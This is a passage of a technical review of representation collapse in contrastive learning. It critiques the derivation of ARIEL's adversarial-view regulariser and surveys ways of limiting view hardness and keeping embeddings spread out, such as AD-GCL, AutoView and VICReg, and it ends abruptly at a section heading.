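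Two changes could explain why the method trains without the regulariser. The first is a simpler attack, which computes the gradient of the ordinary loss once, flips the edges with the largest effect and sets some features to zero. ARIEL instead runs a five-step search that can move features in either direction. In and colleagues argue that flipping features in both directions can make the clean and adversarial views too different. The second change is the view built from features. A node and its neighbours in G_kNN have similar features by construction, so the two versions should vary together, which by the covariance criterion adds to the push away from collapse.

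In and colleagues also tested GRACE with adversarial edge changes alone, without ARIEL's regulariser or the extra view. It reached 82.9% on Cora and 70.6% on CiteSeer. Adding feature flips raised these to 83.4% and 72.5%, and adding feature masks instead raised them to 84.0% and 74.4%. None of these versions collapsed, but ARIEL did not need its regulariser on these two datasets either, so the results don't show the effect of a milder attack on Amazon-Photo.

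SP-AGCL was also faster than ARIEL on Coauthor-Physics, taking 1.8 seconds rather than 7.5 for 100 attacks and 7.2 seconds rather than 12 for 100 epochs. The search for the adversarial view therefore took up more than half of ARIEL's training time.

### Later graph methods

Later papers disagree on whether hard views cause collapse or prevent it. *GPS* (2024) trains a module against the encoder to produce coarser versions of a graph by merging nodes, so that the versions differ from the original but keep its meaning. According to *GPS*, such challenging views "could prevent representation collapse during optimization", because views too similar to the input give the encoder little to learn from.

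The difference from ARIEL may lie in how each method uses its hardest views. GPS makes both weakly and strongly altered views. For a strongly altered view, it requires only that the pattern of similarities to other graphs stay consistent, not that the embedding match the original. ARIEL applies the full contrastive loss to its adversarial view, so the encoder has to match it directly.

*Adversarial Curriculum Graph Contrastive Learning with Pair-wise Augmentation* (2024) addresses the opposite problem from Feng and colleagues. Curriculum training, which moves from easy examples to difficult ones, can run short of difficult examples, so the method uses adversarial learning to give them more weight. ARIEL also gives difficult examples more weight as training goes on, but it raises the weight for all nodes together on a fixed schedule.

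*Adaptive Multi-view Graph Contrastive Learning via Fractional-order Neural Diffusion Networks* (2025) distinguishes dimensional collapse from "view collapse", in which different views end up with the same content. It counters dimensional collapse with encoders that spread their output over more dimensions, and prevents view collapse by penalising views whose main directions line up. Like ARIEL's penalty, this one acts when views agree too much, but the method doesn't need negative pairs. It makes its views with different encoders and trains without an adversary, yet it outperformed earlier robust graph methods under several kinds of attack.

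In *Feature propagation as self-supervision signals on graphs*, Pina and Vilaplana (2023) went further and removed the altered views altogether. Their method trains a network to predict a node's embedding from its neighbours' embeddings, and the neighbours' from the node's. In place of negatives, the loss includes terms that keep the variance of each output near one and the covariances between outputs near zero. They average their results over 20 random initialisations and data splits instead of keeping the best seed, so even one collapsed run would visibly lower the score.

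## Does the information argument behind ARIEL's regulariser hold?

Feng and colleagues derive ARIEL's penalty from the idea that two altered versions of a node should not have more in common with each other than with the original. The derivation has five steps:

1. Given the embedding H of the original, the embeddings H₁ and H₂ of the two views are independent.
2. The mutual information between H₁ and H₂ therefore cannot exceed the mutual information between H and either view.
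3. The same limit applies to the density ratio of each single node.
4. The similarity that training produces can stand in for the density ratio.
5. Training should therefore penalise any node whose similarities break the limit.

*Adversarial Contrastive Graph Augmentation with Counterfactual Regularization*, a later paper by Long, Zhang and colleagues, repeats this account, describing ARIEL as stabilising training by regularising the mutual information between positive pairs. The objections below come from working through the published proof, not from an earlier critique.

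### Independent given the graph, but not given its embedding

For the independence claim, Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*, which introduced GCA, the successor to GRACE. The proof shows that the views' embeddings are independent given the encoder's input, meaning the node's neighbourhood in the original graph. It doesn't show that they are independent given the embedding the encoder computes from this input, which may have lost information.

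ARIEL's own encoder, for example, gives identical embeddings to two nodes joined only to each other. If a view deletes their edge, each embedding depends only on its own node's features, so the two differ. Suppose that a graph consists entirely of such pairs and that the views change nothing except edges. One view deletes each edge with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.5, the overall deletion rates that Zhu and colleagues used for Amazon-Photo. In 15% of cases the embeddings from both views identify which of the two nodes they represent, while the original embedding H never does. The views then share 0.15 bits more with each other than either shares with H, so the inequality fails.

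Such pairs are probably common in ARIEL's sparser samples, like those from Coauthor-Physics. The problem disappears if the encoder gives every node a different embedding, because H then identifies the node and its neighbourhood. The rest of the argument can be tested under that assumption.

The version of ARIEL for whole graphs has a more serious problem, because its penalty includes the adversarial view. The journal version, Feng et al. (2024), also allows this for nodes. The attack builds the adversarial view to differ from the random one, so the two are not independent given the original. For example, if the original were a coin toss and the adversary always chose the opposite of the random view, each view would completely determine the other, however little either revealed about the original.

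The penalty might also have little effect in that version, because it acts when two views are more similar to each other than to the original, and the attack has just made them less similar.

### The inequality concerns averages

The data processing inequality says that processing data cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. Taking H₁ as X, H as Y and H₂ as Z gives the bound that Feng and colleagues use, and this step is correct whenever the independence claim holds.

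Feng and colleagues then write that the inequality holds for each node. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, however, the randomness comes from drawing one of the N nodes with equal probability, so there is one inequality for the whole graph. If the node is fixed, its original embedding is a constant and carries no information, so the inequality for that node reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

If the independence claim holds, every encoder satisfies the inequality, including one that is about to collapse, so the inequality also can't serve as a constraint on training. Measured similarities that appear to violate it are poor estimates of the information, and a penalty justified by the inequality could at most improve those estimates.

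### The missing sum

The density ratio p(a|b)/p(a) is the factor by which seeing b changes the probability of a, and mutual information is the average of its logarithm. This average is never negative, but the logarithm for a single pair can be, as *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) explains. A bound on the average therefore doesn't bound the logarithm for each pair.

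Feng and colleagues offer a separate proof for single pairs. It starts with

p(H₂|H₁) = p(H₂|H) p(H|H₁) ≤ p(H₂|H)

and divides both sides by p(H₂) to get a bound on the density ratio. The equality is wrong. Someone who sees only H₁ does not know which original produced it, so the right-hand side has to add up all the possibilities:

p(H₂|H₁) = Σₕ p(H₂|h) p(h|H₁)

The published proof keeps only the term for the actual original. The terms it drops are nonnegative, so the true value can exceed the bound. The inequality also fails for real-valued embeddings, because p(H|H₁) is then a density and can exceed 1. The same proof appears in the 2024 journal version.

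Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, give the correct formula for two sources that are independent given a hidden variable. Applied to ARIEL, it makes the density ratio between H₁ and H₂ a weighted average of the ratios between H₂ and each original that could have produced H₁. This average can exceed the ratio for a particular original. The formula does imply a weaker bound, that the ratio between two views is at most the largest ratio between H₂ and any possible original. The original with the largest ratio may belong to a different node.

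### A coin that breaks the bound

A small example shows how often the claim for single pairs fails. Suppose H is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and each view is a copy of H, flipped independently with probability 0.1. The two views then agree 82% of the time.

The inequality for averages holds, since the mutual information is 0.32 bits between the two views and 0.53 bits between each view and the original, H. The density ratio between a view and H is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they agree and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if they differ. Between the two views, it is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 if they agree and 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 if they differ.

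| Which views flipped | Probability | Ratio between H₁ and H₂ | Ratio between H₁ and H | Ratio between H₂ and H | d, from the logarithms of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 1.64 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.19 |
| Only H₁ | 9% | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.02 |
| Only H₂ | 9% | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.02 |
| Both | 1% | 1.64 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +4.21 |

According to Feng and colleagues' theorem, the ratio between the views is at most the ratio between H₂ and H. This fails whenever H₂ differs from H, which happens 10% of the time. In those cases the ratio between H₂ and H is 0.2, while the ratio between the views is 0.36 if only H₂ flipped and 1.64 if both flipped. The matching claim for H₁ also fails 10% of the time, and at least one of the two fails 19% of the time.

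The penalty itself is less strict, because it adds the two bounds before comparing. In the table, d is positive only when both views flipped, which happens 1% of the time. At least in this example, the theorem's error therefore matters less in practice than the 10% suggests.

The average of d over all four cases is −0.29, and the inequality guarantees that this average is never positive for exact log ratios. But ARIEL sets negative values to zero before averaging, which gives 0.042, so a model with correct similarities would still be penalised. A penalty that followed from the inequality would average d over all nodes first and apply only if the result were positive.

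### Similarity in place of the density ratio

The argument for using similarity is that InfoNCE trains it to track the density ratio. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) states that the best possible scoring function equals the logarithm of the ratio plus a term that depends only on the anchor. Ryu and colleagues point out that the learned ratio is therefore known only up to a constant and can't be plugged into a formula for mutual information.

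The unknown constant does not necessarily invalidate ARIEL's argument, because the theorem compares two ratios that share a view, and the constant would cancel if that view were the anchor in both. But ARIEL's contrastive terms compare G₁ with G₂ and with the adversarial view, and the original sample enters the loss only through the penalty. So there is no reason to expect θ(H₁, H) to match a density ratio, even at the end of training.

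A single similarity function also cannot represent both kinds of ratio. In the coin example, when neither view is flipped, the original and both views have the same embedding, so every similarity is 1. But the ratio is 1.64 between the two views and 1.8 between a view and the original.

Even where the theory applies, it describes only the best possible scoring function. Feng and colleagues report collapse early in training, when similarities mostly reflect the random initial weights. The penalty is therefore needed when similarity is least reliable as an estimate of anything about the data.

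Suppose the encoder in the coin example maps 0 and 1 to two vectors with similarity s, and the penalty uses these real similarities. When both views flip, d = 2 − 2s. In all other cases d is zero or negative, so the average penalty is 0.01 × (2 − 2s) = 0.02(1 − s). It falls as the two vectors move together and is zero when they coincide, so here the regulariser slightly favours collapse.

The contrastive loss easily outweighs the penalty. With many negatives, the average gap between positive and negative similarities is 0.32(1 − s), so separating the vectors slightly lowers the loss by 0.32(1 − s)/τ. At τ = 0.3 that is 1.07(1 − s), compared with 0.04(1 − s) for the penalty at ε₂ = 2, the largest value Feng and colleagues tried.

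### The penalty at complete collapse

At complete collapse all three similarities are 1, so d = 0 and the penalty is zero for every node. The penalty can't be negative, so complete collapse is one of its global minima. Its gradient also vanishes there, for the same reason as the contrastive loss's gradient, so the regulariser can't move a completely collapsed encoder out of collapse.

The penalty also cannot make training leave a collapsed state where it would otherwise stay. For any weights, the attack produces the same adversarial view with or without the penalty, because it maximises only the contrastive loss. Adding the penalty therefore never lowers ARIEL's loss, and leaves it unchanged at collapse. If every small step away from collapse raises the loss without the penalty, it also does so with the penalty. This holds for any ε₂ and distinguishes ARIEL's penalty from regularisers that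 are positive at collapse.

The penalty also does not protect against dimensional collapse. It compares three embeddings of the same node, never embeddings of different nodes, so it does not measure how widely the nodes are spread. An encoder that puts all the nodes on a single line has a penalty of zero if each node's views have the same embedding as the original.

The penalty can change the route that training takes. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' ablation on Amazon-Photo, where the model collapsed without the penalty and trained normally with it. If the run was near a boundary between collapsing and learning, a modest change to the early gradients could have decided the outcome.

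### How the penalty could still help

The case for the penalty as a heuristic becomes clearer in terms of distances. Write z for the original's embedding, z₁ and z₂ for the views' embeddings, all of length one, and m for the midpoint between z₁ and z₂. Then

d = |m − z|² − ¾ |z₁ − z₂|²

The penalty acts when the views have moved away from the original in similar directions. If both are equally far from z, it acts when they moved in directions less than 60° apart, and so are closer to each other than to z.

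Suppose that each view's displacement consists of a shift s common to both views plus a random part of typical length σ. In many dimensions the two random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to s, and the formula gives approximately

d ≈ |s|² − σ²

Purely random displacements give a negative d, so the penalty does nothing. It acts only on a node whose common shift is larger than the random part of its displacement. ARIEL's random views could well produce such shifts, since they only delete edges and set features to zero.

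A common shift hardly affects the contrastive loss between G₁ and G₂, because both views move together. In the adversarial pair, however, the attack starts from the unaltered sample, so the adversarial view begins near z while the random view begins near z + s. A shift that all nodes share therefore adds to the distance between the two views' average embeddings, and a quarter of the squared distance acts as a penalty on leaving collapse.

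In the earlier example with invented numbers, the distance was 0.4 and the adversarial pair contributed 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 to the gain from leaving collapse. If half of that distance came from the common shift and the penalty removed it, the distance would be 0.2, the contribution would be 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and the adversarial pair would stop pulling the encoder towards collapse. This is consistent with the result for collapse above, because the penalty only steers training towards weights at which the adversarial pair does less harm, and it helps only if such weights exist.

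This account also makes sense of the failure Feng and colleagues describe, in which the model gives a heavily altered sample a higher probability than a mildly altered one. Two views differ from each other by both sets of changes but from the original by only one set each, so each view would normally be more similar to the original than to the other view. When the similarities are in the wrong order, the penalty pushes them back towards the normal one. This explanation doesn't need the density ratio or the data processing inequality.

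The penalty can be strong where it acts. Near collapse, the ordinary contrastive loss rewards an increase in θ(H₁, H₂) at a rate of about 1/τ per node. This rate is 3.3 if ARIEL used the temperature of 0.3 that Zhu and colleagues list for Amazon-Photo. The penalty opposes the increase at a rate of 2ε₂, which is between 1 and 4 for the values that Feng and colleagues tried. At ε₂ = 2, the penalty's rate of 4 would exceed 3.3, so it would push the two views of a penalised node apart. This is a drawback because the encoder leaves collapse along directions in which the views vary together.

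### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to measure, in each of the first few epochs, the share of nodes with a positive d and the distances between the average embeddings of the original, the random views and the adversarial view. If d is almost never positive before the point where the unregularised run gets stuck, the penalty cannot be preventing the collapse. If the distances shrink as the penalty acts, that supports the common-shift explanation.

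Replacing the penalty would test whether the information argument explains its effect. One replacement averages d over all nodes before setting negative values to zero, which is the form the inequality supports. Another drops the comparison between the two views and penalises the distance between m and z. The information argument does not justify this second penalty, so if it prevented collapse equally well, anchoring the views to the original would be the better explanation of why ARIEL's penalty works.

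Switching the penalty on or off during training would test whether it affects only the path that training takes. If so, a run that has already learned should not collapse when the penalty is removed, unless the rising weight on the adversarial pair causes collapse later. A fully collapsed run should not recover when the penalty is added.

The collapse may also have a cause largely unrelated to the views. Feng and colleagues kept the architecture and optimiser settings that earlier methods used on each dataset. In the settings that Zhu and colleagues list for five graphs, Amazon-Photo has a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the next highest. It is also the only one of the five with a plain ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input and passes back no gradient. The other four use variants that let some gradient through.

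These settings are risky together. Adam's first step moves each weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. If the first layer maps Amazon-Photo's 745 features to 256 outputs, the initial weights lie between about −0.08 and 0.08, so one step of 0.1 can change the sign of any of them. A unit whose input becomes negative for every node outputs zero from then on. If this happens to a whole layer, all nodes get the same embedding and the encoder stops learning.

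A run on Amazon-Photo with ε₂ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01 would test this, as would one with a different activation. Each version should be run with perhaps 20 seeds to count how many runs collapse. If the lower learning rate removed the collapse, the ablation would provide little evidence about adversarial views. If collapse remained frequent and the penalty still prevented it, a dead layer would be an unlikely cause, and the measurements of d would matter more.

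## Limits on how hard the view may be

ARIEL's penalty acts on the encoder. The alternative is to limit how far an adversary or a selection rule may move the view from the original.

### A game between generator and encoder

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that two good views share only the information that the later task needs. They call this the InfoMin principle. For an input x with label y, the best views v₁ and v₂ minimise I(v₁; v₂) subject to

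I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Under this constraint, each view on its own still reveals everything about the label that the input does.

To learn such views, they set up a min-max game. A generator g makes the views and learns to lower the information they share, while two encoders learn to raise it:

min over g, max over f₁ and f₂, of I_NCE(v₁; v₂)

I_NCE is the InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information, so a generator that minimises it in effect raises the contrastive loss. The objective does not use the label. A generator that outputs a blank image for every input reduces the shared information to zero, and no encoder can then get below the chance-level loss, so a constant encoder does as well as any other.

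Tian and colleagues ruled out blank images by allowing only an invertible recolouring of each pixel. One view was the first new colour channel, and the other was the remaining two. The three channels together preserve the whole image, but neither view has to preserve any particular information. In most cases the adversarial game still reduced the shared information too far, and runs with identical settings gave very different results. Tian and colleagues then added a classifier on each view, trained on 5,000 labelled images, and trained the generator to keep the classifiers accurate. The table gives accuracy on STL-10 images, starting from two colour spaces, one of which, YDbDr, separates brightness from colour.

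| Views | From RGB | From YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| Original colour channels | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| Game without labels | 82.4 ± 3.2 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| Classifiers only | 79.9 ± 1.5 | 78.5 ± 2.3 |
| Game with classifiers | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 0.3 |

Adversarial view learning without labels gave worse results in the better colour space. Adding labels fixed this, but contrastive learning is mostly used on unlabelled data, so later methods look for a substitute for the constraint that labels provide. *GIMM* (2023), for instance, learns which parts of a graph are important and builds its views based on that.

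A generator with more freedom does more damage. Ferreira and colleagues trained a network adversarially against DINO to zoom, shift and rotate CIFAR-10 images. With no penalty, it zoomed in until the views were a single colour. With a penalty on crop size, the best version allowed only shifts and uniform scaling and reached 83.7% linear-probe accuracy, compared with 86.1% for ordinary random views. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when rotation and uneven scaling were also allowed. Under tight limits, the network produced the same crop whatever the image showed.

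### When different inputs share a view

*Contrastive Representation Learning with Trainable Augmentation Channel* (Koyama, Minami and colleagues, 2021) explains why augmentations that destroy content lead to collapse. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can both produce the view v. An exactly invariant encoder gives all views of one input the same embedding, so all views of x₁ and x₂ have the same embedding as v. If x₂ also shares a view with x₃, the views of all three inputs have the same embedding. If every input can produce the same blank image, an exactly invariant encoder must be constant.

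One dataset was built so that random crops often miss the object. Each image contains a 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digit at one of nine positions on a blank 84 × 84 background. A view is a 20 × 20 crop at one of 289 positions. Counting the positions shows that at least 76% of random crops miss the digit and are identical blanks. Both views are blank in at least 58% of positive pairs, and both show part of the digit in at most 6%.

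On this data, a linear probe reached only 31.6% accuracy on SimCLR's embeddings and 46.0% on the representation before the projection head. These figures understate what the encoder learned, because Koyama and colleagues averaged each image's output over all crops, most of them blank. When they averaged over only the nine crops that best covered the digit, accuracy rose to 93.5% on the representation but only 51.4% on the embeddings, which had therefore lost much of what the encoder learned.

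The encoder could learn something because InfoNCE does not require exact invariance. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each view independently blanks it to 0 with probability b. The cross-view covariance is (1 − b)², which is positive for any b below 1. At b = 0.76 it is 0.058, so a linear encoder still leaves collapse, but takes about 17 times as long as it would without blanks. If an adversary chooses the blank every time, b is 1 and the covariance is zero. Koyama and colleagues likewise expect that an adversary on their data would crop only blank areas and collapse the representation.

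### Perturbation budgets

The simplest limit is a budget, a maximum distance between the view and the input. Image methods from 2020 took theirs from research on adversarial attacks. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced RoCL, which lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The attack, which ARIEL later used too, is projected gradient descent on the contrastive loss. Training treats both the other random view and the adversarial view as positives for the anchor, and a second contrastive term uses the adversarial view as the anchor.

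On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RoCL had an accuracy of 83.7% on clean images and 40.3% on attacked ones. SimCLR had 91.3% and 0.6%, and standard adversarial training with labels had 81.6% and 44.5%.

How hard the views are depends on the attack's objective as well as its budget. When Kim and colleagues kept the budget the same but changed the attack to maximise only the cosine distance to the positive, accuracy fell to 73.5% on clean images and 9.3% on attacked ones.

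*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of arranging the views in a method called ACL. Adding the loss on two adversarial views to the loss on two ordinary views, with equal weights, worked better than contrasting two adversarial views alone or one adversarial view with one ordinary view. ACL keeps separate batch-normalisation parameters for clean and attacked images because they produce different statistics inside the network. After fine-tuning with labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that started from ACL reached 82.2% accuracy on clean images and 52.8% on attacked ones, compared with 79.9% and 49.4% from random weights. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that a later method, AdvCL, improved on both RoCL and ACL by a large margin with a design closer to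 RoCL's.

RoCL and ACL apply the full attack to every batch from the start, and neither has a term against collapse. They may still train successfully because their attack budget is small. An attack of 8/255 moves an image by at most about 3% of the greatest possible distance between two images, whereas ARIEL's limit on features allows half. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the budget alone, and even a small budget can exceed the spread of the data along directions in which the images hardly vary.

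### A penalty on dropped edges

Suresh, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning*, replaced the fixed budget with a price. In their method, AD-GCL, a small network reads a graph G and assigns each edge a probability of being dropped. The encoder f then compares the original with the thinned graph t(G). The objective is

min over t, max over f, of I( f(G); f(t(G)) ) + λ × (expected share of edges dropped)

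The generator lowers the shared information by dropping edges but pays λ times the share it drops. (The paper defines its edge weight once as the probability of keeping an edge and once as that of dropping it. The penalty makes sense only with the second definition.)

A theorem about graph contrastive learning with a learned view generator shows why a limit is necessary. It assumes a graph network as powerful as a standard test for telling graphs apart, and guarantees that, with the best encoder and generator, a graph's representation contains at least as much information about the label as the generated view does. That guaranteed minimum can be zero if the generator is allowed to remove whatever carries the label.

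The effect of λ follows from the scale of the two terms. In the paper's formula, the estimate of shared information uses cosine similarities with no temperature. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the estimate can change by at most 4. At λ = 5, the penalty for dropping every edge is 5, more than the generator could gain. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1. Suresh and colleagues measured the same pattern. By the end of training, the generator dropped about 80% of edges at λ = 0.1, more than 60% at 0.3, and almost none at 5 or above.

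Accuracy in the classification tasks hardly depended on λ, even when most edges were deleted. Deleting edges removes much less information than cropping an image to a blank region. A molecule without its bonds still has its list of atoms, so views of different molecules rarely coincide, which probably explains why λ had so little effect.

With the default λ = 5, AD-GCL scored 73.3% on COLLAB and 85.5% on RDT-B, two social-network datasets. Random edge dropping, with a ratio tuned on held-out data, scored 72.0% and 83.7%. On DD, the default was no better than random dropping. Training at the default ends with almost no edges dropped, so Suresh and colleagues suspect that the benefit arises during training, as the generator learns which edges are redundant.

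### Keeping the original recognisable

Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Self-Regularized Adversarial Views for Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, limit the generator by what the network itself can still recognise. Their method, AutoView, builds mainly on DINO, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher, a slowly moving average of the student. The generator chooses two image operations in sequence, such as a change of contrast or a blur, and learns how often to use each. The objective is

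max over g, min over the student f₂, of H( f₁(v₁), f₂(v₂) ) − H( f₁(v₁), f₁(x) )

where f₁ is the teacher and H is cross-entropy, which is low when two outputs agree. The first term rewards the generator for views on which student and teacher disagree. The second rewards it for views that the teacher still matches to the original x. Unlike ARIEL's penalty, the second term trains only the generator. A layer that reverses the sign of the gradient lets one backward pass update both networks, so the search adds almost no cost.

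Tang and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet for 100 epochs and measured accuracy with a k-NN classifier, which labels an image by its nearest neighbours. Removing the second term lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 69.5%. In a faster scheme that starts with small images and enlarges them in stages, it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 66.8%. In a 20-epoch test of that scheme, accuracy fell only from 47.7% to 47.4%, so the larger drop probably developed later in training, unlike the early collapse in ARIEL.

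In AutoView, the list of permitted operations mattered more than the adversarial generator. With a list designed for supervised training, which includes geometric distortions, random choice gave 59.7% and the generator 63.5%. With AutoView's own list, which omits those distortions, random choice gave 69.3% and the generator 69.9%. After 10 epochs, retraining from scratch with the finished policy and training with the live generator both gave 42.7%. AutoView's gain over random choice therefore seems to come from the mix of operations it finds, with little added by adapting them to the encoder's current state.

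### Learning the views with the encoder

A generator can also work towards the same goal as the encoder. Koyama and colleagues treat augmentation as a noisy channel from an image X, through a random crop T(X), to an embedding Z. They train the encoder and the distribution of crops together to maximise

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

where H is now entropy. The first term favours embeddings that spread out over images, and the second favours crops whose embeddings identify the image. Blank crops reduce the total, so training moves away from them. If every crop is equally likely, two approximations turn this objective into SimCLR's loss.

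Without a further limit, the crop distribution sometimes shrank to the single crop that best distinguished the training images, and the representation did not generalise. A small added reward for the distribution's entropy keeps several crops in use. On the digit data, 99.8% of the crops drawn from the learned distribution showed part of the digit. Linear-probe accuracy was 95.5% on the embeddings and 97.3% on the representation. The test is clear, but the dataset was built to make blank crops common, and the generator only had to choose among 289 positions.

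Cooperation therefore also needs a limit on how easy the views may be. *Bringing Your Own View* (2022) trains two graph generators and includes InfoMin in their reward, because generators rewarded only for agreement can settle on trivial solutions. InfoMin lowers the information shared between the views, which pushes the generators to behave differently.

*AutoPRL* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learns representations of vehicle routes through a road network. Dropping random junctions can remove most of a route, so the method leaves the route intact and varies its embeddings. Two variational autoencoders, networks that learn a probability distribution for each junction's embedding, each generate a slightly different version of the route. The method uses no adversary to make these views hard, and its design limits information loss, so it does not test how hard a view an encoder can tolerate.

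### Choosing the hardest of several random views

Selecting among random views, as in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, limits how hard the view can be without a generator or a penalty, because every candidate comes from the ordinary augmentation. Four views give six pairs. If a fraction p of random pairs is useless, the selected pair is useless at most 6p of the time, since this can happen only when at least one of the six is useless. Eight views give 28 pairs, which raises the bound to 28p. An attack that searches for the worst view has no such bound.

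SimSiam did best with four views. With eight, it still beat ordinary training but scored 0.05 points lower than with four. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the views had become too hard, but the difference is too small to establish this. DINO and iBOT, a related method, also improved. With small vision transformers trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, their linear-probe accuracy rose by 1.08 and 1.23 points respectively. The extra forward passes made training 1.6 to 2.2 times slower.

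Choosing the easiest pair of views made the model collapse, with 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A lower limit on hardness also matters, at least for methods without negatives.

The bound on useless pairs does not rule out the negative covariance that selection among very noisy views can cause.

### Does it help to start easy?

The case for a gradual start is that an untrained encoder is easier to attack. In the linear model, suppose that an embedding has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and that an attack on one view can move it by up to κ. The worst attack moves every embedding towards the average, and the covariance between the two views is

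s² − 0.8κs

It is positive once the spread of the embeddings, s, exceeds 0.8κ, where κ is the shift the attack can cause. In the earlier example with 100 input numbers, κ was 2, so the threshold is 1.6. The untrained encoder had a spread of 0.51 and the trained one had a spread of 5. By this calculation, a warm-up should last until the measured spread passes the threshold, and choosing a fixed number of epochs means guessing when that will happen. The rule comes from a linear encoder and has not been tested on real networks.

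There is little controlled evidence. The closest is Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of overlap schedules, where a hard start lowered SimSiam's accuracy by 34 points. This supports avoiding a hard start but does not show that gradually increasing difficulty helps, because the easy-to-hard schedule barely changed accuracy and the two schedules were not exact reverses of each other. Breaks from the hard views may also help. Alternating one of the harmful limits with ordinary training turned a 0.80-point drop in accuracy into a 0.10-point gain.

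Tang and colleagues' scheme with growing images supports the same conclusion. They searched for the best strength of random augmentation in each of four stages and found 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale of 10. Accuracy rose from 69.2% with the usual hand-designed augmentation to 70.1%. But image size and the set of operations changed along with the strength, so the gain cannot be attributed to the strength schedule. ARIEL's schedule raises the weight of the adversarial loss, not the strength of the attack.

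Hard views can also be introduced after the encoder is trained. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (Eikenberry, Liu and Lee, 2025) freezes a pretrained encoder and trains a small network on top of it to ignore chosen changes to the image. On STL-10, this raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 71% to 94% on rotated images and from 58% to 86% on noisy ones, while nearly preserving the distances between the original features. The frozen encoder cannot collapse, but the added network can still lose information, and training it with SimCLR's loss badly distorted the features.

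### A solution that training may not reach

The limits above keep a good solution available, but they don't ensure that gradient descent finds it. ARIEL limits changes to both edges and features, yet it could still collapse on Amazon-Photo without its penalty. AD-GCL's theorem describes the best encoder and generator but doesn't show that training reaches them.

Limiting how much information a view may lose does not rule out collapse. The view x′ = −x loses none, so it meets the InfoMin constraint for any label, yet it leaves a linear encoder stuck in collapse. A budget on the size of the change gives more protection, since a small enough change cannot reverse the covariance between the views along a direction in which the data vary widely. But the encoder must also give that direction enough weight, and an untrained one may not.

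A limit like AutoView's has another weakness early in training. The teacher's outputs must differ between images before they can be used to distinguish a ruined view from an intact one. When the outputs are all nearly the same, the second term is nearly the same for every view and hardly restrains the generator.

No limit on the views can rescue a run that has already collapsed completely, because the gradient stays zero however easy the views become.

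## Regularisers that keep embeddings spread out

A spread regulariser acts directly on the embeddings, whereas a limit on the views protects the encoder only indirectly. It is an extra loss term, computed on a batch, that is high when the embeddings have little variance or fill few dimensions. It compares embeddings of different inputs, so it penalises a constant encoder, unlike ARIEL's penalty, which compares only embeddings of the same node. Most of these terms come from methods that train without negatives and so need another way to rule out a constant encoder.

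### Variance and covariance in VICReg

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, built a loss from three terms. Take a batch of embeddings with d outputs each, and let Varⱼ be the variance of output j over the batch. The variance term is

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max( 0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + ε) )

with ε = 0.0001. An output with a standard deviation of 0.4 adds about 0.6/d, and one with a standard deviation of 1 or more adds nothing. The covariance term is

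c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

where C is the covariance matrix of the batch. It penalises outputs that vary together. The third term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the two views. The loss adds 25 times the distance, 25 times v and 1 times c, with v and c computed separately for each view's batch. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs reached a linear-probe accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

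The ablation below trained for 100 epochs with different weights.

| Weight on distance | Weight on variance | Weight on covariance | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |

The covariance term can't prevent collapse alone, since constant outputs have zero covariance. The variance term can prevent collapse alone, but the output dimensions then duplicate each other and accuracy drops.

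Three rows collapse even though they include the variance term. Part of the reason may be that shrinking the outputs reduces their covariance. If all 8,192 outputs vary together with standard deviation s, then c = 8,191 s⁴, and with equal weights v + c is lowest at s = 0.03. But the same calculation gives a higher s for the weights 1, 10, 1, which collapsed (0.07), than for 5, 5, 1, which trained well (0.05). Bardes and colleagues also use "collapse" for a run without the distance term, which they say fails to learn good representations. Some of these rows may therefore be runs that failed to learn although their embeddings stayed spread out.

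Adding the variance term also raised the accuracy of SimSiam without batch normalisation from 35.1% to 67.3%. When its predictor network was removed as well, SimSiam collapsed without either regularisation term, but reached 56.8% with the variance term and 66.1% with both the variance and covariance terms.

### Cross-correlation in Barlow Twins

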